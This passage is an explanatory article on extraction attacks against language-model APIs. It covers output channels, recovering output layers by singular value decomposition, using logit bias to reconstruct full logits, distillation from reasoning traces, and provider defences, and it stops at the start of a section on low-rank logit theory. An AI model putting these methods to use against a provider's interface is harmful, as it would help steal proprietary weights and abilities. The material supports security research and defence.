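# How far LLM extraction attacks generalise across architectures, tasks and exposed outputs

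## What extraction attacks take and which outputs they use

In an extraction attack, an attacker tries to recover something private from a language model by querying it through its public interface. Typically a company runs the model on its own servers and sells access through an API, which customers' programs use to send prompts and receive replies. The company keeps the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, private. The attacker sends prompts as a customer would and works from the replies, without needing to break into anything. Tramèr and colleagues described such attacks on simpler machine-learning services in 2016, and researchers have since adapted them to large language models.

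Each attack relies on particular outputs from a particular interface, and those outputs largely determine how well the attack carries over to another model, task or interface.

### How a model produces a token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the body of the network turns the whole sequence into one list of numbers, the hidden state. A final matrix, the output layer, converts the hidden state into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the system draws one token according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

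Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole process up to the draw as

$$f(p) = \operatorname{softmax}(W \cdot g(p))$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $g$ is everything in the network before the last layer, so $g(p)$ is the hidden state. It contains $h$ numbers, and $h$ is the hidden dimension. $W$ is the output layer, a matrix with $l$ rows and $h$ columns, where $l$ is the size of the vocabulary. The product $W \cdot g(p)$ is the list of $l$ logits. Softmax gives token $i$, with logit $z_i$, the probability

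$$\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the original logits minus 2.41. A user who sees every log-probability therefore knows the logits except for one constant added to all of them. If the API returns only the chosen token, a single call reveals very little about the logits.

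In real models $h$ is much smaller than $l$. Carlini and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, Meta's family of openly released models, which have hidden dimensions from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. The logits are therefore computed from a much shorter list of numbers, which creates a regularity that an attacker can exploit. The formula doesn't specify $g$, so it applies to any network that ends in this kind of output layer.

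### What attackers want, and what counts as success

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups attacks by whether they extract a model's functionality, its training data or its prompts. It counts both recovering weights and copying behaviour as extracting functionality. It is better to separate these two, because they use different outputs and have different standards of success. An attacker may therefore be after any of four things: the model's weights, behaviour, training data or prompts.

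Abilities are the broadest target. The attacker sends the target model $M$ many prompts $x$, collects the replies $M(x)$ and trains a surrogate model on the pairs, a procedure known as distillation. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, the attacker looks for

$$M' = \arg\min_{M' \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}(M'(x), M(x))$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models the attacker could train and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far a surrogate's reply lies from the target's. Nothing in this requires the surrogate to resemble the target on the inside.

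Parameter extraction attacks try to recover a model's weights or facts about its design, such as the hidden dimension. Zhao and colleagues consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, but Carlini and colleagues extracted the output layers of two OpenAI production models.

Hidden prompts are instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text. These instructions have commercial value because two products may run on the same model and differ mainly in their prompts. Attacks can also recover training text that the model memorised. Zhao and colleagues count a training passage as extracted when a reply's similarity to it exceeds a threshold, so a reported recovery rate depends partly on that threshold.

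Attacks that produce a copy are judged by two standards, which Carlini and colleagues take from Jagielski and colleagues (2020). Accuracy means that the copy performs as well as the target on some kind of task, while fidelity means that it gives the same outputs as the target, including the mistakes. Strict fidelity requires the outputs to match on every possible input.

A surrogate can match the target's accuracy and still often disagree with it. Suppose each model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. If they fail on different questions, they are both right on only 80 and disagree on the other 20. That matters little to an attacker who wants a cheap substitute, but a lot to one who wants to study the target's weaknesses on a private copy. Neither standard applies directly to hidden prompts and training text, where the attacker recovers text that must be compared with the original. For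 prompts, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking both whether the recovered wording has the same meaning and whether it makes the model behave in the same way.

### The output channels

An output channel is a kind of information that an interface returns. The table lists channels from most to least informative, with examples of what an attacker might seek through each.

| Output channel | What the user receives | Example targets |
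|---|---|---|
| Full logits | A raw score for every token in the vocabulary | Parameters |
| Full log-probabilities | The same scores, shifted by one unknown constant | Parameters, abilities |
| Top log-probabilities | Values for the few likeliest tokens only | Parameters, abilities |
| Reasoning trace | The text the model writes before its answer | Abilities |
| Reasoning summary | A shortened version of that text | Abilities |
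| Final text | The answer alone | Abilities, hidden prompts, training text |

The ranking is rough because it is based on how much each channel reveals about the model's scores. A reasoning trace contains no scores, but someone who wants to copy a model's skill at mathematics may prefer a full trace to a handful of log-probabilities. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes traces as an especially rich training signal, because they show the surrogate how to break a problem into steps as well as what to answer.

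Commercial interfaces have moved towards the outputs at the bottom of the table. As of 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production interface that returned full logits. Libon and colleagues reported in June 2026 that log-probabilities were once common, but that many providers had restricted them because of the extraction risk.

At OpenAI the availability of log-probabilities depends on the model and its settings. In the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, developers on the company's forum have posted a working request for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, an older small model. For models of the GPT-5 series, a developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". However, the developer who opened the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* obtained log-probabilities from both of those models by setting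 the reasoning effort to "none", though the values disappeared when the request also demanded a fixed output format. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026, does not accept that setting, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. The workaround therefore probably fails for Astra, but this is an inference, and OpenAI may handle the newer model differently.

The evidence on Google's Gemini models also comes from forum posts. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that log-probabilities for these models stopped working overnight. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that it is intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in the other thread had lost them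 for that model too.

Anthropic's compatibility layer lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the corresponding field in the reply empty. It also ignores logit bias, an input setting that lets users add a number to the logits of chosen tokens. Attackers can use logit bias to reveal tokens that would otherwise fall outside the few most likely ones an interface returns.

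Raw reasoning traces have become just as scarce among these companies' closed models. OpenAI shows users only summaries of o3 and o4-mini's reasoning, according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Google returns only the final output by default but lets developers switch on summaries, according to *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese page of its developer documentation. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, omits the text of its reasoning unless the developer requests a summary, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. OpenAI's gpt-oss models do expose the raw trace, according to *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, but OpenAI has published their weights, so anyone can run them without an API.

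Providers have also restricted what users can send to a model. Response prefill lets a user write the opening words of a reply, which the model then continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended it for skipping preambles and enforcing formats. Libon and colleagues report that Anthropic removed prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek still offers it. On Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic now returns an error when users of the compatibility layer try to lower the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.

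A correct description of an attack in a 2024 paper may therefore be little guide to what an attacker could do through a leading interface in late 2026. Any claim that an attack works should include the interface and the date.

### Describing an attacker

Most research describes an attacker's resources with one number. Zhao and colleagues, for example, specify only a query budget. Libon and colleagues argue that this leaves out too much and describe an attacker by three things, $(Q, D, P)$. The query budget $Q$ is the total number of calls the attacker can make. The data budget $D$ is the number of distinct prompts available to them. The interface profile $P$ lists the input channels, the processing the provider applies to the model's output before returning it, and the output channels.

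Suppose an attacker wants to copy a model's skill at summarising contracts and has 1,000 contracts, so $D = 1{,}000$. With $Q = 1{,}000$, they can get one summary of each. With $Q = 3{,}000$, they can ask again wherever the first summary was poor and train the surrogate on the better one. With $Q = 500$, they have to choose which contracts to use. If the provider then replaces full reasoning traces with summaries of those traces, only $P$ changes, and the attacker has less to train on.

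$Q$ and $D$ are separate because more calls cost money and may run into rate limits, whereas good new prompts take work to produce. Libon and colleagues tested one defence and found that the verdict on it changed with the query budget and with whether prefill was present.

They treat all work on the attacker's own computers as free, including filtering the replies and training the surrogate. This is reasonable for judging a defence, because the provider can't control that work, but less reasonable for predicting who will attempt an attack, because training a large surrogate is expensive.

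The framework also suits some attacks better than others. Libon and colleagues designed it for distillation, where good prompts are scarce. Carlini and colleagues could recover an output layer with random prompts, so the data budget hardly constrained them. They counted tokens, which determine the price, and queries, which determine how long the attack takes under a rate limit.

Two attackers with equal budgets and the same target model can face different interface profiles because one of them signed up earlier. Claude returns its reasoning in encrypted blocks, which developers send back with each new turn of a conversation. Anthropic explains in *Preserved thinking* that its API now rejects a request if the user has edited the conversation before such a block, and gives protection against distillation as the reason. The rule covers every API account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but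 only accounts created on or after August 31, 2026 for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

### The claim that single-aspect attacks adapt poorly

Zhao and colleagues argue that most attacks go after only one part of a model, and that this narrow focus makes them less thorough and less able to adapt to defences. They recommend that researchers combine several techniques to overcome specific defences.

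The descriptive half of this claim is plausible. Most of the attacks that Zhao and colleagues review fit into one category of their taxonomy, although they cite an exception, a 2021 attack by Chen and colleagues that extracted both a model's functionality and private attributes of its users. They assert the causal half without reporting any experiment in which a combined attack outlasts a single one, or citing one at that point.

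The closest support for the claim that specialised attackers fail to adapt is a table that rates types of defence against types of attack. The table rates control of the model's outputs as highly effective against the copying of abilities but low against parameter recovery. It rates protection of prompts as highly effective against prompt theft and weak against everything else. No figures are given to support these ratings. Even taken at face value, they suggest that defences are specialised, which doesn't show whether specialised attackers can adapt.

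"Combining" techniques is also ambiguous. An attacker might have two techniques available and use whichever still works, or might chain them so that one depends on the other. Suppose each technique has a 50% chance of surviving a given change, independently of the other. The attack then has a 75% chance of surviving if either technique is enough, and a 25% chance if it needs both. Combining techniques could therefore make an attack more robust or more fragile.

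### Four tests of generalisation

The claim concerns defences. Whether attacks generalise is a wider question, and it divides into four tests that researchers often run together.

To test an attack on a new architecture, the attacker keeps the same method and interface but targets a model with a different internal design. In distillation, the surrogate's design can also differ from the target's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that distillation becomes practical as the architectures of commercial models converge. That would make distilling into a different architecture a hard test, but they do not measure the effect.

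The attacker can also try the surrogate on a *new task*, for instance by training it on replies to mathematics problems and testing it on code. Generalising across tasks matters most to an attacker who wants general abilities, since no set of prompts covers everything a large model can do.

The interface changes when the provider adds, removes or reshapes a channel, as Google did when it withdrew log-probabilities. The target model may stay the same.

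A provider can add a defence while leaving the channel open, either by altering the outputs or by monitoring customers for suspicious patterns of use. How well this works depends heavily on whether the attacker can adapt. Libon and colleagues found that tests of defences that alter outputs mostly assumed an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. An attack that fails under those conditions might succeed after a small adjustment.

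The line between a changed interface and an added defence is blurry. A provider may summarise reasoning traces to speed up its replies, to hinder copying, or both. Libon and colleagues recommend judging a change by its effect on the attacker, which outsiders can check, rather than by the provider's intent.

Success on one test is weak evidence of success on the others. Carlini and colleagues' output-layer attack closely recovered the layer in models from three open families, GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA. But the attack needs an interface that returns log-probabilities or accepts a logit bias, and a provider can withdraw both without changing the model.

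## Recovering the output layer from logits

Carlini and colleagues recovered the output layers of two OpenAI models using little more than linear algebra. They describe the attack as the first to extract precise information from a deployed transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

### A model with four tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension, or width, of two. Its output layer is

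$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An attacker sends three prompts. The hidden states stay inside the model, and the attacker sees only the logits.

| Prompt | Hidden state (private) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 5) | (0, 5, 5, −5) |

The third list of logits, (0, 5, 5, −5), is twice the second list minus the first, so it adds no new information. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two lists, because two numbers determine every list. If the four logits could take arbitrary values, up to four lists could be independent. An attacker who keeps sending prompts and never finds more than two independent lists can conclude that the width is two.

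### The rank argument

With a real model, the attacker sends $n$ random prompts and places the resulting logit lists side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$. If $H$ is the private matrix whose columns are the $n$ hidden states, then

$$Q = W \cdot H$$

The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent columns, and a product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors. $W$ has $h$ columns, where $h$ is the width, so the rank of $Q$ is at most $h$. It equals $h$ if $W$ and $H$ both have rank $h$. Carlini and colleagues argue that this almost always holds, because it fails only if the hidden states for random prompts, or the columns of $W$, happen to lie in a space of fewer than $h$ dimensions.

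Computers round numbers, which slightly spoils the exact relationships between columns. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, which rewrites the matrix as

$$Q = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The entries on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, called singular values, measure how much the data vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Exactly $h$ of them would be above zero without rounding, but rounding makes the rest tiny instead of zero. The attacker therefore sorts the values from largest to smallest, finds the largest ratio between one value and the next, and takes the number of values before that drop as the estimate of the width.

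Log-probabilities work almost as well as logits. They differ from the logits by a constant that varies from prompt to prompt. These constants would make the estimated width one too large, but subtracting the average from each prompt's log-probabilities removes them.

### From the width to the layer

The same decomposition also yields the output layer, though in a scrambled form. In the four-token example, the attacker can set the first two logit lists side by side and get

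$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = W \cdot \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the output layer multiplied by an unknown $2 \times 2$ matrix, $G$. The third row is still the sum of the first two, and the fourth is still their difference, but the multiplication doesn't preserve the rows' lengths or the angles between them.

More queries would not reveal $G$, because a model with output layer $W \cdot G$ and hidden states $G^{-1}$ times the original ones would return the same logits for every prompt. For a real model, the attacker computes $U \Sigma$ from more prompts than strictly necessary to improve precision, and again obtains $W \cdot G$ for some unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$.

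The undetermined part of $W$ is small when the vocabulary is large. $W$ contains $l \times h$ numbers, where $l$ is the vocabulary size and $h$ is the model's width, and $G$ contains $h \times h$, so the undetermined fraction is $h/l$. LLaMA 7B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so the fraction is about 13%.

### Results on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six models with published weights, which let them check the recovered layer against the real one. They measured the error by finding the matrix $G$ that best aligned the two layers and then taking the root-mean-square difference between them.

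| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | $6 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |

A randomly initialised matrix would have an error of about $2 \times 10^{-2}$, 30 to 670 times larger than the errors here. The recovered widths are uncertain by one or two, so the estimate of 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B matches the true width of 2,048 within that margin. This estimate required slightly more than 2,048 prompts, because with fewer prompts than the width, every new list of logits is still independent of the earlier ones and no drop appears.

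GPT-2 Small is the exception, with an error of 11 dimensions. To find out why, the researchers ran 10,000 prompts through the model and examined its hidden states. At the default numerical precision, the states varied in only 757 directions. At a higher precision they varied in all 768, but far less in about a dozen of them than in the rest. The attack had measured how many dimensions the model effectively uses, which in this case is slightly fewer than it was designed to have.

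### Results on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then attacked five of the company's production models. They measured widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for $1 or $2 each. Measuring the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right but asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo.

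Of OpenAI's production models, "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports extracting the full output layer only for ada and babbage, at a cost of $4 and $12. The errors were $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and $7 \times 10^{-4}$, close to those for the GPT-2 models. To protect the weights, the researchers did not extract the gpt-3.5-turbo layers, but they estimated what extraction would cost. The paper's headline figure of under $2,000 is for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The estimate for the chat version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, was $8,000.

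Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, arrived at the same method independently and did publish an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a version released in January 2024 and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed a width of 4,096, reasoning that designers traditionally choose powers of two and that faulty outputs can only raise the measurement. If about 500 of the outputs were corrupted, a model of width 4,096 would look like one of width 4,600.

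The guess that the width is a power of two is less well supported than the measurement itself. The same researchers tested their method on Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, and the drop came exactly at each model's true width. Many models break the power-of-two convention: babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and two of the LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. All three widths are multiples of 512, as is 4,608, which falls inside the measured range. A width of 4,608 would explain the result without assuming 500 corrupted outputs. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650, but the public evidence doesn't settle the exact width.

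Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably had around 7 billion active parameters, as most known transformers of width 4,096 do. This inference depends on their earlier guess about the model's width. They note that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

### The final layer must be linear

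The rank argument puts no conditions on what happens before the hidden state, so the differences between GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA didn't matter, and in principle the network needn't even be a transformer. The subject of the prompts doesn't matter either, because the output layer is the same whether the model is writing code or poetry. (Low rank across whole sequences of text is a separate regularity, which doesn't depend on this layer.)

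Most language models normalise the hidden state just before the output layer, rescaling it to a standard size, which might have complicated the recovery. One form of normalisation, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the state's entries, removing one dimension. However, every LayerNorm model that Carlini and colleagues surveyed then adds a learned constant, which restores the missing dimension.

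The same quirk also lets an attacker test whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, a variant that skips the centring step. If the attacker subtracts the average logit list from all the others, the learned constant cancels and the measured width of a LayerNorm model falls by one. The width of an RMSNorm model stays the same. The test correctly distinguished the open models, and ada and babbage both showed the fall expected of LayerNorm.

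Low numerical precision didn't protect the models. Companies often store weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. The rounding adds a little noise to the logits, but the attack recovered the width of LLaMA 7B equally well at all three precisions, with the same number of queries.

### The vocabulary must be larger than the width

For most language models this condition holds easily, and vocabularies have been growing. It fails for models that read and write single bytes.

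A byte has 256 possible values, so a byte-level model needs a vocabulary of only about 256. Suppose such a model has a width of 4,096. Every list of logits has 256 entries, so $Q$ has 256 rows, and

$$\operatorname{rank}(Q) \le \min(l, h) = \min(256,\ 4096) = 256$$

The number of independent lists stops growing at 256, however many prompts the attacker sends. It would also stop there if the width were 1,024 or 8,192, so the attacker learns only that the width is at least 256.

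Recovering the layer fails for the same reason. In the four-token example, the third logit was always the sum of the first two, and the fourth was always their difference. A byte-level model's logits have no such fixed relationships, because 4,096 hidden numbers are more than enough to produce any combination of 256 logits. The outputs therefore fill the space of all possible lists of 256 logits, which doesn't determine the layer's weights, of which there are about a million.

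Finlayson and colleagues name several published designs of this kind, including ByT5 and MambaByte, and conclude that switching to one would fully prevent the attack. This is the most expensive defence they consider, because the provider would have to train a new model.

### The attacker must see enough logits

To measure the width $h$, an attacker needs logits for the same set of more than $h$ tokens on more than $h$ prompts. For Pythia-1.4B, that is over 4 million logits. Recovering the whole layer requires logits for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, which would have been far too few if the API hadn't also accepted a logit bias.

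With a large enough bias, an attacker could lift any tokens they chose into the visible top five, then subtract the known bias from the log-probabilities returned. The results still differed from the logits by a constant, but it was the same for every token in a reply, so comparing each token with one fixed reference token cancelled it. By working through the vocabulary in small groups, the attacker could reconstruct the complete list of logits for a prompt. The most efficient version that Carlini and colleagues tested took one query for every four logits and recovered them to 23 bits of precision.

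Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API sometimes gave slightly different outputs for identical requests, perhaps because copies of the model were running on different hardware. They could work around this by checking which version each reply came from, but they would need to collect more outputs. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that collecting enough would cost about $500 if the API were consistent and about $2,700 if it switched between four versions.

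They also point out that an attacker has to do this only once. After that, about $h$ logits from a new prompt are enough to calculate all the others. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, they estimate that this reduces the calls needed for each full output from 20,000 to 800. If someone publishes the result, other attackers can use it without repeating the work.

### What the providers changed

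Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing it. According to the researchers' post announcing the work, Google changed its interface first, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024.

OpenAI's customers noticed the change at once. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer observed that the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the log-probabilities that the API returned. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, reported the same thing and added that the API could now return the 20 most likely tokens instead of five. OpenAI had apparently expanded the API's output while making the attack harder. The combination of logit bias and log-probabilities had exposed the logits, and OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities.

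The change made the attack require more queries but didn't rule it out. Even without log-probabilities, an attacker can keep increasing the bias on a token until the model chooses it, and the bias needed shows how far that token's logit was below the highest one. The best version that Carlini and colleagues devised took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as before, and was accurate to 18 bits. The number of queries probably can't fall much further, because a reply of one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. The researchers calculate that their method is within a factor of two of the resulting minimum.

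Removing logit bias would go further. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an interface without it. Carlini and colleagues thought that other settings, such as temperature, might also leak logits, but they didn't demonstrate this. Customers have legitimate uses for logit bias, including blocking unwanted words, so Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a block-list, which would let customers forbid tokens but not promote them.

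### Rankings without numbers

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) later complicated the case for a block-list by showing that an attacker can approximate the output layer from token rankings alone. A ranking lists the tokens from most to least likely and gives no probabilities.

If two tokens' logits tend to rise and fall together from one prompt to the next, so do their ranks. Given enough rankings, an attacker can estimate how strongly each pair of tokens is correlated, and the output layer largely determines these correlations. The attacker then applies singular value decomposition to the ranks as if they were logits. In theory this works when the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution and every token's logit varies by about the same amount. In experiments on Pythia-70M, a small open model, the first assumption was only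 roughly true and the second held well for most tokens. The attack still recovered the layer approximately, and its accuracy improved with more rankings.

An interface with a block-list reveals rankings indirectly, because forbidding the most likely token exposes the next one. But recovering the output layer from them takes very long rankings. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M, using a sister model trained on slightly different data for comparison. The recovered layer matched the target better than the sister model's own layer did only when the rankings covered more than about 16,000 of the 50,304 tokens. OpenAI let customers bias at most 300 tokens per request. A block-list with the same limit would reveal only about the top 300 ranks, so on this evidence a short block-list is still a sound defence, as is returning only the top 20 tokens, provided customers can't influence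 which tokens those are.

### Changing the model instead of the interface

Carlini and colleagues also propose two changes to the model itself. One is to split the output layer in two, with a nonlinear function in between. The first part would expand the hidden state to a length $t$ greater than the vocabulary, and the second would turn the result into logits. The logits would no longer be confined to a low-dimensional space, so an attacker could learn nothing about $h$ from their rank. But with a vocabulary of 100,000, the second part would need more than 10 billion weights, more than the whole of LLaMA 7B.

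The other proposal takes much less compute and works on a model that is already trained. The provider adds extra columns to the output layer and feeds them random noise. If the noise is weak enough, the model's predictions barely change, but the attacker counts the extra columns as real dimensions. The method made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, look like a model of width 1,024. It hides the layer less well than the width, because the real layer's outputs still lie within the larger space that the attacker recovers, although the attacker would have to work out which part of that space is genuine.

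Providers could also add noise directly to the logits. More noise makes the recovered layer less accurate but also makes the log-probabilities less useful to honest customers.

### Why the method stops at one layer

The attack requires the map from the hidden state to the logits to be linear. Softmax is applied afterwards, and taking logarithms of the probabilities recovers the logits up to an additive constant. Every earlier layer applies nonlinear functions, so the rank of the outputs gives no information about the weights there. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer.

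The output layer is also a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B it contains 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, 0.4% of the total. In LLaMA 7B it is nearly 2%. The researchers saw no immediate practical consequences of an attacker learning it. An attacker who wanted the model's abilities would still need another method to recover them, such as distillation after the attack.

The output space an attacker recovers also goes out of date. Finlayson and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of Pythia-70M, saved at different points in training, and found that the outputs of one checkpoint didn't fit the space recovered from the checkpoint before or after it. The method carries over easily from one model to the next, but the attacker has to run it again whenever the provider retrains the output layer.

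### The cost of removing the ambiguity

An attacker can use normalisation to learn more about the output layer, but this takes far more resources. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) calculates the increase.

In simplified form, normalisation gives every hidden state the same length, so all the states lie on a sphere. The output layer stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipsoid. In the four-token model, the hidden states would lie on a circle and the logits on an ellipse within a flat plane. The rank attack finds the plane. An attacker who could also find the ellipse would know how the layer stretches each direction, which narrows the unknown matrix $G$ down to a rotation or reflection. Queries alone can't narrow it further, because Carlini and colleagues proved that rotating everything inside a transformer in a coordinated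 way leaves its outputs unchanged.

Finlayson and colleagues were mainly interested in the ellipse as a signature. Someone who knows a model's ellipse can check whether a list of log-probabilities came from that model. In their tests on outputs from four open models, the true source was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The plane would make a poor signature because any mixture of logit lists collected from the model also lies in it, which makes it easy to forge. All known methods of forging a point on the ellipse require an attacker to recover the ellipse first.

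Fixing an ellipse in $h$ dimensions takes about $h(h+3)/2$ outputs, whereas finding the plane takes only about $h$. If the API returns a few log-probabilities at a time, the total cost grows slightly faster than the cube of the width. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the researchers estimated the following costs:

| Model | Assumed width | Outputs needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
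| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model at gpt-4-turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

For comparison, Carlini and colleagues had estimated about $12 for babbage-002's layer without the ellipse.

The attacker then has to fit an ellipse to the outputs. The time this takes grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width makes it 64 times longer. Finlayson and colleagues succeeded with a model of 1 million parameters and a width of 64. They also timed ellipse fits in up to 256 dimensions and extrapolated that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they warn against taking the figure literally. They have not proved that no shortcut exists, so they call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable. The 2026 work on rankings has a stronger guarantee, because Finlayson and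 colleagues proved that constructing an output layer to match a given set of rankings is NP-hard. This means that no efficient method for every case is known or likely, though some cases could still be easy.

### Why exact extraction of smaller networks does not carry over

Before anyone had recovered a layer of a language model, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) extracted entire image classifiers with one hidden layer almost perfectly in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Their attack started from the input side, whereas the attack on language models starts from the output.

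Their method relies on a particular nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a network with one input $x$ and one hidden unit:

$$f(x) = 3 \cdot \max(0,\ 2x - 4)$$

The graph of this function is flat until $x = 2$ and then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker who can choose $x$ freely finds the bend, where the unit switches on, and measures how much the slope changes there. The change is the product of the two weights, $2 \times 3$. The attacker can't tell these weights from 1 and 6, but a network with weights 1 and 6 and a suitably adjusted constant would behave identically.

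A real classifier has many inputs and many hidden units, and each unit produces its own bend. At each bend, the attacker nudges the inputs one at a time and compares the changes in slope, which gives the relative sizes of that unit's weights. The attacker then uses more queries to determine their signs. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can recover the second by ordinary least squares.

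Jagielski and colleagues tested this on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. For networks with up to 50,000 parameters, the copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. At 100,000 parameters it disagreed on two. The largest of these extractions took about 1.2 million queries. On a dataset of colour photographs the results were the same for networks of equal size, because the method doesn't use the training data or depend on the task.

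Even ReLU networks are harder to extract when they are deeper. The bends from different layers appear together, so the attacker has to work out which layer each one belongs to. The attacker also can't directly control the inputs to a unit in a later layer, since those are the outputs of other units. Later researchers extended the approach to deeper ReLU networks, but Carlini and colleagues explain why none of these attacks works on a production language model.

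The most basic obstacle is that finding a bend requires changing the input by a tiny amount and watching the output, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. Production models also use other activation functions, many of which are smooth and have no sharp bends, along with components such as attention that the ReLU methods can't handle. Production models are also many orders of magnitude larger than any network that researchers have fully extracted. Jagielski and colleagues assumed that they could read logits as 64-bit numbers, while production APIs return fewer digits. In a deep network, small errors in the first recovered layer grow with each layer that follows.

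## Logit structure that does not depend on architecture

The output-layer attack works on any network that ends in a linear layer, but it recovers only that layer. A separate line of theory studies how to recover the model's whole behaviour without assuming anything about its internals. It treats a language model as a probability distribution over texts and looks for regularities in that distribution. If a regularity comes from learning language and not from the network's design, an attack that exploits it should work on any architecture.

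*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, October 2025) reported a low-rank structure in logits that does not depend on architecture. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, December 2025) proved that, if a strong enough version of this structure holds, anyone who can read a model's logits can copy the model efficiently. The evidence for the structure is fairly good, but the proof needs a far stronger version than anyone has measured.

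### The matrix of histories and futures

Take a text and cut it in two. The first part is the history $h$ and the second is the future $f$. After reading both, a model gives each possible next token $z$ a log-probability. Subtracting the average over the vocabulary $\Sigma$ gives the centred logit:

$$L(z \mid h \circ f) = \log \Pr(z \mid h \circ f) - \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z' \in \Sigma} \log \Pr(z' \mid h \circ f)$$

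Here $h \circ f$ means the history $h$ followed by the future $f$, and $|\Sigma|$ is the vocabulary size. The matrix has one row for each history and one column for each pair of a future and a next token.

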